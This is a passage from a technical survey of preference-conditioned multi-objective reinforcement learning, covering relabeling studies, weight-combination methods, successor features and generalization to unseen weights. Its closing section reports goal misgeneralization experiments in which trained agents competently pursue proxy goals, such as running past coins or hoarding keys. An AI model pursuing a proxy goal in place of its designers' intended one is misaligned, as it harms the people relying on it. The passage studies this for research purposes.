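The size of the rewards may explain some of the low correlations. A tower is worth about 2,700 times as much as one unit of experience, so even a small weight on towers may be enough to make the agent attack them, and raising that weight further would change little. A correlation near zero can therefore come from a policy that uses its weights correctly.

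### What a negative correlation shows

A perfect optimizer with three objectives can earn less on one of them as that objective's weight rises. But when the test weights are spread evenly, it is unlikely to produce the correlation of −0.66 seen in Snake.

Raising the first of the three weights cannot lower an optimal policy's return on the first objective if the other two weights keep the same ratio. When an experimenter draws weights uniformly from all possible combinations, that ratio is statistically independent of the first weight. Tests at a first weight of 0.2 therefore average over the same distribution of ratios as tests at 0.6. As the first weight increases, the average return on the first objective must rise or stay level, and so must the average rank of that return. With enough uniformly drawn weights, an optimal policy cannot have a negative rank correlation between weight and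 return on any objective.

With only 30 weightings, the ratios do not match exactly, so a slightly negative value could arise by accident, but −0.66 would be very hard to get this way. The −0.16 for food was not statistically significant.

But the argument assumes that the environment stays the same, and in Snake it probably didn't. Each batch of test episodes used one weighting, so the other snakes changed their behaviour too. If a weighting makes all the snakes more careful, fewer die, leaving fewer remains to eat, so even a snake that pursues its weights perfectly will earn less from remains. To rule this out, an experimenter could vary one snake's weights while keeping its opponents' weights fixed.

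The agent may also have learned little about eating remains. Eating another snake's remains adds only 0.009 points even at a weight of 0.9, while dying subtracts 0.1 points at a weight of only 0.1. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest a problem with the reward design. The negative correlation shows that a user can't get more of this behaviour by raising its weight, but it doesn't show whether the learned policy or the changed opponents are responsible.

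A high positive correlation doesn't prove that a policy is optimal either. If a robot's speed return rises steadily from 4.0 to 4.1 across the full range of weights, the correlation is perfect, even if a return of 10 was possible. Correlation tests only the direction of the response, so checking whether the response is large enough requires a comparison with the best achievable return, as in the nutrient tree.

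### Relabeling past experience

Many algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. Each entry records the situation, the action, every reward component, the next situation and the weights the agent received. Because the components are stored separately, the program can replace the weights and calculate the new weighted reward exactly, so the same experience can be used to train for many weightings.

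The practice is related to *hindsight experience replay*, a method for training agents to reach goals. A robot that sets out for the bakery but ends up at the library has still shown a way to reach the library, so the program relabels the trip as if the library had been the goal. Some researchers similarly relabel a trip with the weights that match the returns it earned. If the robot received weights of (0.5, 0.5) and earned returns of (9, 3), the trip's label becomes (0.75, 0.25).

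The analogy is weak because a trip that earns (9, 3) is not necessarily the best trip for someone whose weights are (0.75, 0.25), whereas a trip that ends at the library does prove that the route leads there. The labels also depend on units. If the designer counts energy in units half the size, the same trip earns (9, 6) and its label changes from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.4).

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that relabeling helps. They added it to CAPQL, an existing preference-conditioned algorithm, and trained simulated robots on six movement tasks, with five runs per task. Average hypervolume rose in five tasks and fell in the sixth, a running cheetah. The fall and three of the gains were statistically significant. Average expected utility rose in four tasks. The largest improvement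 was for a humanoid, whose expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four algorithms on nine tasks, usually with 16 runs for each of the 36 combinations. Relabeling lowered expected utility in 19 combinations, by up to four times the standard deviation between runs. It raised expected utility in one combination and had no clear effect in the other 16.

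The usual relabeling rule sets negative returns to zero before converting them into weights. An energy cost is always negative, so its new weight was always zero. On the four tasks with such costs, between 86% and 100% of the new labels either put all the weight on one objective or weighted every objective equally. Rescaling each return to its observed range corrected this fault and removed the apparent harm entirely on one task. The 19 harmful cases are those that remained after the correction.

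Bonin and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to *preference coverage collapse*. Suppose that early in training the delivery robot takes the fast route whatever weights it receives, earning (10, 0) each time. Relabeling turns every set of weights into (1, 0), so the network is trained only to act for someone who cares solely about speed. Each update is correct for its label, but the labels cover only a small part of the range of possible weights.

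Several results support this explanation. The critics' prediction errors were smaller after relabeling in 34 of the 36 combinations, which is evidence against unreliable labels as the cause. The harm also appeared only when the program replaced most of the weights. On a hopping task, replacing a quarter or half of them had almost no effect, while replacing three quarters lowered performance by half a standard deviation and replacing all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations. In three of four badly harmed cases that the researchers examined in detail, performance held up near the weights the agent had practised with and fell steeply elsewhere.

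They measure the damage by *abandoned preference mass*, the share of weightings on a grid for which the utility available from the relabeled agent's returns is less than 90% of that available from an agent trained without relabeling. This share averaged 69% across the harmed cases.

The repair blends the two sets of weights instead of replacing one with the other:

w_used = 0.75·w_requested + 0.25·w_achieved.

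If the robot always achieves (1, 0), a request for (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.4, 0.6), and the speed weights used in training still run from 0.25 to 1. With this blend, abandoned preference mass fell from 69% to 6%, and performance recovered in 16 of the 19 harmed cases. Blending helped more than full relabeling in the one case that relabeling had helped, and did harm in one of the 16 cases that relabeling had left unaffected.

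Abandoned preference mass correlated at −0.73 with the effect of relabeling on performance, but Bonin and colleagues point out that both numbers come from the same sets of returns, so the measure expresses the harm as lost coverage but does not independently explain it. The experiments that varied how many weights to replace are better evidence for the cause. The measure also ignores which weights produced which return, so it would not detect an agent that responded to the weights backwards.

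The two studies conflict on the hopping task with two objectives. Both used CAPQL, but Shianifar and colleagues report a rise in expected utility from 2,371 to 2,943, while Bonin and colleagues found a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. Differences in method could explain this. Shianifar and colleagues kept the original entries in the buffer, tried training batches with 30% to 70% relabeled data, and drew many of the new weights from near the original ones. On some tasks they also filtered out unsuitable labels. Bonin and colleagues' results suggest that relabeling up to half the data is harmless.

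The explanation is not certain. In their general description, Bonin and colleagues say the program stores the relabeled entry beside the original. That would preserve half the requested weights, but their account of the collapse depends on nearly all of them being replaced. Training also lasted 300,000 steps in one study and 150,000 in the other. Running both recipes in the same set-up would settle whether the explanation is correct.

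Yang and colleagues had already reused stored experience with randomly drawn weights, which spreads training over the whole range. Bonin and colleagues tried uniform relabeling on two tasks and found no clear effect, so it matters which weights the program trains on. A network that predicted each route's time and energy for every road and then weighed the two would depend less on training at each setting. The collapse suggests that these networks learned much of their behaviour separately for different weights, although a network can't predict the results of routes it has never taken.

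### Where training combines the objectives

A training program can combine the objectives at several points in an update, even when the weights and rewards are the same. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared four of these points for a simulated humanoid that walks in a given direction. The weights controlled five aspects of its style: energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. A separate reward for walking correctly kept a fixed weight. They tried these methods:

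- **Reward level:** add up the weighted rewards at each step and train one critic on the total.
- **Advantage level:** train a critic for each objective, then add up the weighted advantages.
- **Loss level:** calculate a separate PPO objective for each advantage, then add these up.
- **Gradient level:** calculate a separate parameter update for each objective and, where two conflict, remove the part of each that opposes the other. The method is called PCGrad.

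If the critics were exact, the reward and advantage levels would give the same total, because the advantage of a sum of rewards is the sum of their advantages. Differences between them must come from errors in the critics or other details of training. Loss-level training differs because PPO limits the size of each update. Under the usual setting, it stops encouraging an action once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value when the data were collected.

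For example, a trip on the hill road has advantages of 3 for time and −6 for energy. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the total is 1.2, so the trip was better than average overall. Suppose earlier updates on the same data have already made the hill road 1.3 times as likely, which is over the limit. Advantage-level training then makes no further change, because a positive total would only increase the probability further, which the limit prevents. Loss-level training applies the limit to each objective separately. It blocks the increase from time but not the decrease from energy, so it makes the hill road less likely.

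The researchers then raised one style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 equal steps, keeping the other four in the same ratio. As the weight rises, an optimal policy's return on that objective can't fall. They defined responsiveness as the average slope of this return against the weight. Because the steps are equal, this is the total change in return divided by the change in weight, so a responsiveness of 0.45 means the return rose by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. They defined leakage as the average absolute slope of the returns on the other objectives, and selectivity as responsiveness divided by leakage.

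The table shows averages over three training runs for this humanoid in the ProtoMotions system and for another humanoid in the MimicKit system. Expected utility here uses the return that each weighting actually produced.

| System and method | Expected utility | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.763 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
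| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.568 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.572 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions, gradient | 0.558 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.776 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.771 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards early gave about twice the responsiveness of combining them later, but more than twice the leakage. Huang and colleagues suggest that separate critics keep the objectives apart for longer, which makes control more precise but narrower. In MimicKit, the advantage-level policy had slightly higher expected utility, and responsiveness barely differed. The only pattern that appeared in both systems was lower leakage when the rewards were combined later.

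The later methods also earned only about half as much walking reward in ProtoMotions, even though the weight on that reward was fixed. They may have leaked less because they learned less from the same amount of training, since a policy that changes little has little to leak. This would fit the MimicKit results, where all the methods learned to walk about equally well and the differences in leakage were much smaller.

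High selectivity helps a person steer a robot, but it doesn't show that the policy optimizes its weights. When objectives conflict, weighing them properly requires giving up one for the other. In the town where the possible returns are (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10), a perfect optimizer goes from (0, 10) to (10, 0) as the speed weight rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Speed gains 10 points and energy loses 10, so selectivity is 1, lower than any value in the table.

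The averages also hide large differences between objectives. In ProtoMotions, the researchers checked how often the higher of two smoothness weights gave the smoother walk. The order was right for 89% of pairs with reward-level training, but only 53% with advantage-level training, little better than chance. The advantage-level policy's return on smoothness rose by less than 0.01 over the whole range of weights. A user could steer that policy's foot height well, with 98% of pairs in the right order, but had almost no control over its smoothness.

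The sweeps are much better evidence than hypervolume that Huang and colleagues' policies respond to the weights, because the sweeps show the returns changing with the input. Huang and colleagues also argue that their policies had hypervolumes of 0.10 to 0.32, while a policy that ignored the weights and scored about 0.5 on all five objectives would have a hypervolume of 0.03. But a policy that ignored the weights and scored 0.8 on each objective would reach 0.33.

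### One policy that sets the weights of another

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) uses a preference-conditioned policy as part of a larger system. The policy makes animated characters and a two-legged robot imitate recorded human movements. It receives seven weights. Most are for matching different parts of the recording, such as foot position or body speed, and one is for smooth motion, which often conflicts with accuracy.

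Training took about five days, after which the researchers could adjust the weights without retraining. The real robot shook more than the simulated one during a dance, and a higher smoothness weight reduced the shaking. They changed the weights during a double pirouette, using a high velocity weight at the start to build up spin and a higher smoothness weight at the end. Finding these settings took about a day.

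They then trained a second, higher-level policy to choose the weights, keeping the first policy's network frozen. The second policy observes the character and the movement to imitate, and outputs the seven weights that the first policy receives. Its reward comes from another network, trained to distinguish simulated movements from recorded ones, and is higher when the simulated movement looks real. This reward was not among the seven used to train the first policy.

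In 80,000 test episodes of 30 seconds each, the average error in joint angles was 9.55 degrees with the chosen weights and 10.02 degrees with equal weights throughout. A separately trained network was also worse at telling the movements from real ones with the chosen weights. The researchers did not compare the second policy with the best single set of weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the weights over time.

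The weights the second policy chose often made sense. For example, the velocity weight rose briefly at the start of a spin, and weights on accuracy rose during two punches. Alegre and colleagues suggest reading the weights as a description of what makes a movement look real at each moment. This reading depends on the first policy doing what its weights imply. But the second policy would get just as much reward if the seven numbers were arbitrary codes for different styles of movement, as long as the codes gave it the same range of behaviour.

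Two results provide some independent evidence about the first policy. In tests on the full set of movements, raising the smoothness weight raised the smoothness return. The researchers also sampled 8,192 weightings for each of three movements and found that none of the resulting policies was beaten on all seven objectives by another. An optimal set of policies would pass this test, but a worse set can too, because a policy needs to be ahead on only one objective to avoid being beaten on all seven.

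An ordinary PPO policy trained only on equal weights learned faster and earned a higher total reward under those weights than the preference-conditioned policy did. The researchers expect longer training to narrow the gap. When they measured it, the conditioned policy followed its weights but did not fully optimize the weighted sum of rewards.

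## Weights and environments not seen in training

A preference-conditioned policy trained on every weighting in one environment may respond correctly to each by repeating the behaviour it learned for that weighting. De las Heras Molins and colleagues drew their training weights from the full range of possible weightings, so their controllability tests used weights similar to those seen in training. Harder tests would withhold weights from the middle or the extremes of the range during training, or keep the weights familiar and change the environment.

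### What each test can show

In the town with the hill road (10 minutes, 30 units of energy) and the canal path (16 minutes, 18 units), the best route changes at a time weight of 2/3. Suppose training uses only time weights below 0.2 and above 0.8. The robot learns to take the canal path at low weights and the hill road at high ones, but any switching point between 0.2 and 0.8 fits its training equally well. A network that interpolates smoothly between the two might switch at 0.5, and so take the hill road at 0.6, where the canal path is still better. A robot that predicts each route's minutes and energy and then weighs them would switch at 2/3, even though it never trained on weights near that point.

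This is a test of *interpolation*. It can distinguish the two robots at a weight of 0.6 but not at 0.25, where copying the behaviour for the nearest practised weight also gives the right answer.

*Extrapolation* means responding to weights beyond the practised range. For example, the small network that scores the hill road as a + b·w1 might practise only with time weights up to 0.5. The combined advantage of a hill trip is 3·w1 − 6·(1 − w1) = 9·w1 − 6, which is −2.4 at a weight of 0.4 and −1.5 at 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, one hill trip at each of these weights lowers a by 0.195 and b by 0.0855 in total. Because b is now negative, the robot becomes less likely to take the hill road as the time weight rises. At a time weight of 0.9, where the hill road is clearly better, the robot takes it only 43% of the time, and further practice with the same weights lowers that percentage. The network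 learned the wrong relationship between the weights and the route even though each update was correct for its own weights.

Success at weights outside the training range is also easy to overrate, because a robot that has only learned to drive faster as the time weight rises will often do well at extreme weights without comparing any outcomes. Such a habit is harder to rely on when a weight's sign is reversed. For example, a designer who wants to drain the battery might give time a weight of 0.2 and energy a weight of −0.8. A detour that takes 20 minutes and uses 40 units of energy then scores 28, against 22 for the hill road and 11.2 for the canal path. The detour is slower than the hill road and uses more energy, so no positive weights would have led the robot to practise it.

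Changing the environment is the only one of these tests that applies to a fixed-weight policy. Success in many unfamiliar towns supports the behaviour claim, but failure could mean that the robot can't drive there, is following old habits, or is competently pursuing a proxy goal.

### Predicting outcomes before applying the weights

Some agents can use new weights because of how their designers built them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at each step as φ·w, where φ lists measurable features of the step, such as minutes and energy, and w gives their weights. For a policy π, the agent learns

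ψ(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γ·φ(2) + γ²·φ(3) + ...],

the expected discounted total of each feature if it takes action a in situation s and follows π afterwards. These totals are called *successor features*. They extend the successor representation from visits to places to any outcome the designer can measure, and the value of an action is ψ(s, a)·w.

As with the successor representation, revaluing an old policy under new weights doesn't produce the best policy for them. The agent therefore stores successor features for several policies and chooses the action with the highest value under any of them:

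choose a to maximize max over i of ψ_i(s, a)·w.

This rule is called *generalized policy improvement*. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them, because the agent can follow one policy for part of the way and another for the rest.

Suppose the delivery robot leaves its depot through one of two gates. Beyond the hill gate, it can choose between returns of (10, 0) and (7, 6) for speed and energy saving. Beyond the canal gate, it can choose between a ring road worth (8, 3) and a towpath worth (0, 10). The robot has stored the best policies for speed weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Both policies send it through the hill gate, and both would send it along the ring road if it were at the canal gate.

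The designer now sets the weights to (0.2, 0.8). The stored policies score 2 and 6.2 through the hill gate. Both score 4 through the canal gate, because they would take the ring road there. The robot chooses the hill gate and earns 6.2, although the towpath would have earned 8. If the robot started at the canal gate, it would choose the towpath immediately, provided it had tried it in training, since only one decision would remain. The robot applies the new weights correctly in both cases. Its mistake at the depot comes from predictions that assume an old policy will make all the later decisions.

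There is a limit on how much the robot can lose in this way. Let v\* be the best return vector under the new weights w, and let v_j be the return vector of the policy stored for weights w_j. Since v_j is the best under w_j, v\* can't score higher than v_j there, and it follows that

v\*·w − v_j·w ≤ (v\* − v_j)·(w − w_j).

For the policy stored at (0.5, 0.5), the right-hand side is (−7, 4)·(−0.3, 0.3) = 3.3, and the actual loss is 1.8. If φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector at any step, no return vector can be longer than φ_max/(1 − γ). Replacing v\* − v_j with its greatest possible length gives Barreto and colleagues' bound:

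loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

Here ‖w − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest error in the predicted values. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance from the nearest trained weights. The bound is also very loose. In the example, that distance is 0.42, so with γ = 0.9, φ_max = 10 and exact predictions, the bound allows a loss of about 85, far more than the reward from any trip.

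Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method of reusing old policies, whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. Weights often changed sign from one task to the next, but both signs were common throughout and the agent kept learning during each task. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could reuse knowledge quickly, not that it could extrapolate to reversed signs.

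A test with a simulated robot arm comes closer to extrapolation. The arm had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. Its features were the negative distances to all 12, with a weight of 1 for the current target and 0 for the rest. Each test on an untrained target therefore put all the weight on a feature that had zero weight in training. Performance on the untrained targets improved while the arm was learning the other four. The bound uses the distance between weight vectors, which is √2 for any two different targets, even if they are side by side. This distance can therefore be a poor measure of how similar two tasks are.

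An agent like this is a useful standard of comparison because it is built to represent the trade-off. Its mistakes with new weights in a familiar environment come from its stored policies or its predictions. It loses this advantage in a new town because its predictions describe the streets where it trained.

### Networks that receive the weights as an input

An ordinary preference-conditioned network has no built-in step that multiplies outcomes by weights, so it must learn any such calculation during training. Kubo and colleagues point out that earlier researchers using single-network methods typically assumed, without checking, that the policy would vary regularly with the weights, and relied on the network to generalize.

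*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design between the two. The method multiplies the weights by a matrix H, estimated from past rewards, to get a longer vector z = H·w, and then values actions as F(s, a, z)·z, where F is a neural network. The multiplication by z resembles successor features, but F also takes z as an input because what happens later depends on the agent's policy. The network therefore still has to generalize to new values of z. Chen and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than other multi-objective methods when training used only a few sets of weights. They attribute this to separating knowledge about the environment from information about rewards. A more direct adaptation of the method they started from had performed poorly, probably because it did not concentrate on the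 situations that mattered for the weighted rewards.

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested gaps and extremes separately. They used recordings of six simulated robot tasks, with each recording labelled with the weights behind the behaviour. Their "Shattered" data have gaps in the range of weights, and their "Narrow" data lack both ends. MODULI learns to generate likely future states for given weights and then picks actions that lead to them. The table compares it with MORvS, an earlier method, by the squared distance between the returns each method earned under missing weights and a network's prediction of the best possible returns, so lower is better.

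| Task | MORvS, gaps | MODULI, gaps | MORvS, missing ends | MODULI, missing ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160 | 140 | 370 | 250 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 70 | 290 | 170 |
| Hopper | 1,100 | 220 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| Swimmer | 16 | 6 | 39 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 650 | 150 | 1,450 | 280 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,240 | 2,380 |

Both methods did worse with missing ends than with gaps in all six tasks. This suggests that extrapolation was harder, though the comparison is rough because the two tests cover different weights and the reference is a prediction. MODULI deviated less than MORvS in every gap test, but more at the missing ends in both Hopper tasks.

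Much of this would not have shown up in hypervolume. On Walker2d, MORvS had a hypervolume of 5.14 million with or without gaps in the data, although its deviation within the gaps was more than four times MODULI's.

Given weights absent from the data, MODULI's basic model tended to reproduce the behaviour recorded for the nearest weights, which Yuan and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. They added a second network that learns how the generated behaviour changes when the weights shift slightly. For missing weights, MODULI starts with the behaviour generated for the nearest recorded weights and adds this change in proportion to the distance between the two sets of weights. If a swimming robot's strokes get wider as the weight on speed rises, MODULI widens them further for a speed weight above those in the data.

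This improved results on most of nine tasks with missing ends, although the range of good returns extended only slightly beyond the data. It continues a trend in behaviour without comparing outcomes. Where the best behaviour changes gradually, continuing the trend may give the same result as comparing outcomes. In the delivery town, where the best route switches at a weight of 2/3, continuing a trend from lower weights would miss the switch.

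*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for how a newer system, FP2, performs under weights missing from its training data. The researchers, a different group from the one that ran the nutrient-tree test, withheld 30% of the data and trained FP2 on a broad set of recordings, then on the best of them. The score compares the direction of FP2's returns with that of the reference returns, where 1 means the same direction, 0.5 a right angle and 0 the opposite direction.

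FP2 scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on four of the six tasks without any training in the gaps, but 0.85 on Ant and only 0.54 on Hopper with two objectives. Another 1,000 training steps on data from the gaps raised the Hopper score only to 0.60, so the missing weights did not fully explain the low score. Across the full range of weights on the same task, the second stage of training slightly improved the set of returns the policy reached (hypervolume rose from 20.1 to 20.8 million) but made the policy much worse at producing the returns requested (the direction score fell from 0.92 to 0.56).

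Yang and colleagues report that FP2 beat MODULI on hypervolume in 11 of 12 comparisons with expert data. Yuan and colleagues published different figures for MODULI, which would reduce the count to 10. FP2's training also includes a term designed to keep behaviours for neighbouring weights similar but distinguishable. Its success on weights not seen in training may therefore be partly due to smoothness that the designers built in.

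Neither set of experiments used negative weights, so they do not show what happens when a weight's sign is reversed. In both, the networks learned mainly by imitating labelled recordings. The weights indicated which behaviour to copy, and did not combine rewards into the updates as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. The results show that networks can fill in a missing part of the relationship between weights and behaviour, but not that they weigh outcomes.

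### Familiar weights in many environments

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six families of environments, with five training runs each. Some algorithms could run on only some families. The environment's physics, layout or game stage changed after each training episode. For algorithms that use linear weights, the researchers drew new weights for each test episode.

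Their main score compares the agent's hypervolume with that of the best known returns for the same environment, which often come from specialists trained only in that environment. They first rescale each objective so that its values among those best returns range from 0 to 1. A perfect agent scores 1 in every environment. The table gives the best average for each family, after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results.

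| Environments | Best algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
| One-legged hopping robot | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | MORL/D SB | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava and several goals | MORL/D SB | 0.37 |
| Running cheetah robot | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

GPI-LS, which builds on generalized policy improvement and is designed to reuse knowledge across weights, can still score close to zero when the environment varies.

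The scores provide limited evidence about unseen environments. For most families, training and test settings came from the same ranges, and the tests often used values at the edges of those ranges. The clearest test of a new environment used a Mario stage that was withheld from training but shares visual features with three others. Scores there were negligible, which Teoh and colleagues interpret as evidence that the agents had memorized sequences for particular stages. But even the best agent was poor at Mario in general, so the low scores at least partly reflect limited capability and provide little evidence of what the agent would have pursued if it could play well.

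In the lava grid, Teoh and colleagues recorded the routes two agents took through one layout under three weightings of the lava and time penalties. The agent trained only on that layout consistently took the best routes. The agent trained on many layouts wandered apparently at random. It still scored above zero because it passed over the goals as it wandered, though it incurred heavy penalties.

The score also can't show whether an agent used its weights, because it is based on hypervolume. Rescaling returns of (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) gives (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1). The two extremes add no area because each has a zero, so an agent that earns (7, 6) whatever its weights gets a perfect score. To test internalization, an experimenter would need to record which weights produced which returns in each new environment.

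Another of Teoh and colleagues' results comes closer to this. In each test environment, they measured the multi-objective agent's best performance on the hopping robot's standard single reward, which combines speed, control effort and a bonus for staying up. Several multi-objective algorithms beat an agent trained on that single reward by large margins. One did best with a high weight on speed under normal conditions, a balance of speed and torso height on a slippery floor, and an emphasis on torso height and low effort in the hardest environment.

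In any environment, an agent that perfectly optimized its input weights would do best on a fixed weighted reward when given that reward's own weights. The need to change the weights suggests that they were partly selecting a style of movement. But the robot could not observe friction directly, and had to infer it from its current state and its last two states and actions. Choosing different weights for a slippery floor gives it information about the floor that it might otherwise lack, so the result may reflect poor perception as much as poor use of the weights.

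Teoh and colleagues also identify a problem with algorithms that keep an archive of the best policies found so far. Suppose one policy earns returns of (9, 8) in an easy town, and another earns (4, 3) in a difficult town where nothing better is possible. If the algorithm compares these returns directly, it discards the second policy. The archive gradually fills with policies suited to environments where high returns are easy to earn, so an agent may later fail in a difficult town for lack of a suitable policy.

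The FP2 experiments changed the environment much more. The network trained on five robot tasks and then had 1,000 training steps to adapt to a sixth. According to Yang and colleagues, it outperformed both a network trained from scratch and a version of MODULI adapted in the same way. They acknowledge that their tests do not separate what the network learned about trade-offs from what it learned about moving robots in general. Training it on the same five tasks with shuffled weight labels would help to separate the two, because the movements would stay the same but the labels would be useless.

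### Language models and new weights

A language model can receive objective weights as text in its prompt, for example as an instruction to weight accuracy at 0.7 and brevity at 0.3. The same three tests apply, but a pretrained model may already write less when the prompt gives brevity a larger weight, even without reward training. A sensible response to unseen weights could therefore come from the model's understanding of the prompt rather than from reward training. Comparing the model before and after reward training would show how much that training added.

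Wording and numbers may also carry different amounts of information. FP2 received its weights both as numbers and as sentences from fixed templates. Removing the numbers lowered hypervolume on all six robot tasks, on one of them from 3.70 × 10¹⁰ to 3.21 × 10¹⁰. Removing the sentences had little effect except on that task, where hypervolume fell to 3.53 × 10¹⁰.

Designers can also apply the weights outside the network, as Liang and colleagues did when they combined the scores of separately trained policies. In theory, this works for new weights because no network has to learn them. Suppose a model can give a short or a long response and initially chooses each half the time. One policy is trained with a reward of 1 for the long response, because it is correct, and another with a reward of 1 for the short one. If each maximizes its reward minus a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the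 initial model, the correctness policy chooses the long response 73% of the time and the brevity policy chooses it 27% of the time.

The log-odds of choosing the long response under these preferences are 1 and −1. Weights of (0.75, 0.25) give a weighted sum of 0.5, which corresponds to choosing the long response 62% of the time. Weights of (1.5, −0.5) give 2, or 88%. Both results exactly match the best policy for the weighted reward, although neither set of weights was used in training and the second includes a negative weight.

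The result is exact for whole responses, but a program that writes one token at a time combines only the scores for the next token. Each policy's score for that token reflects how that policy would finish the response, but the combined policy may finish it differently. The delivery robot made a similar mistake at its depot when it assumed an old policy would choose the road beyond the gate. Liang and colleagues gave positive weights to all three rewards in each of their settings, so those tests did not cover a reversed reward.

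Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks lacks even this guarantee, because a network's output does not generally change in proportion to its parameters. The averaged network may behave like a sensible compromise, but an experimenter has to check this at each new weighting.

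## Agents trained where two goals coincide

Researchers study goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues a proxy goal, by training agents in situations where two goals always coincide. They then separate the goals and watch where the agents go.

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for touching a coin, which Langosco and colleagues always placed at the end of the training levels. Suppose a designer split those points between two reward weights, c for touching the coin and 10 − c for reaching the end. Whatever the value of c, the agent would receive 10 points at the same moment, so the updates to its network would be the same. Two runs that start from the same network and use the same random numbers would produce identical agents with c = 10 and c = 0. No test of the agent's behaviour or its network's internals could recover c, because nothing in the agent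 depends on it.

When the coin is not at the end, the agent still has to go somewhere, so something other than the weights must determine where it goes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally in a lemma. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, then it may produce one that competently pursues the second goal in the new situation. The lemma shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favour some of these agents over others, and we need experiments to find out which.

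### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents to play CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it. They could still avoid enemies and obstacles in program-generated levels they had never seen, so they had not simply memorized a sequence of moves.

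The researchers also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In another experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could identify it by shape or colour but not by location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, because a designer who wanted it to seek yellow objects would have used the same training reward.

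In the fourth environment, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, uses up one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

This result can be expressed as a wrong weighting. The training reward gives a chest a weight of 1 and a key a weight of 0. For a later version of the game, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the proxy goal as a reward of η for each chest and 1 − η for each key. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with η = 0.5 should collect all 3 keys and open 3 chests, much as an agent that values only chests should. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the two agents should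 behave differently. Under the proxy, collecting every key and opening every chest earns 6.5 points, while collecting only the 3 keys needed to open the chests earns 3. Collecting the spare keys lowers the true return, because later rewards are discounted. If it delays the last chest by 35 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, that chest is worth only about 70% as much.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it found them more often than it earned rewards. More generally, they expect networks to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

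### Shields without monsters

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect even though the training experience contained the information needed to avoid it. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

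The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples would do well in training. In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the 25-step agent kept collecting shields and so got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agent collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them, but more than one that wanted them only for protection.

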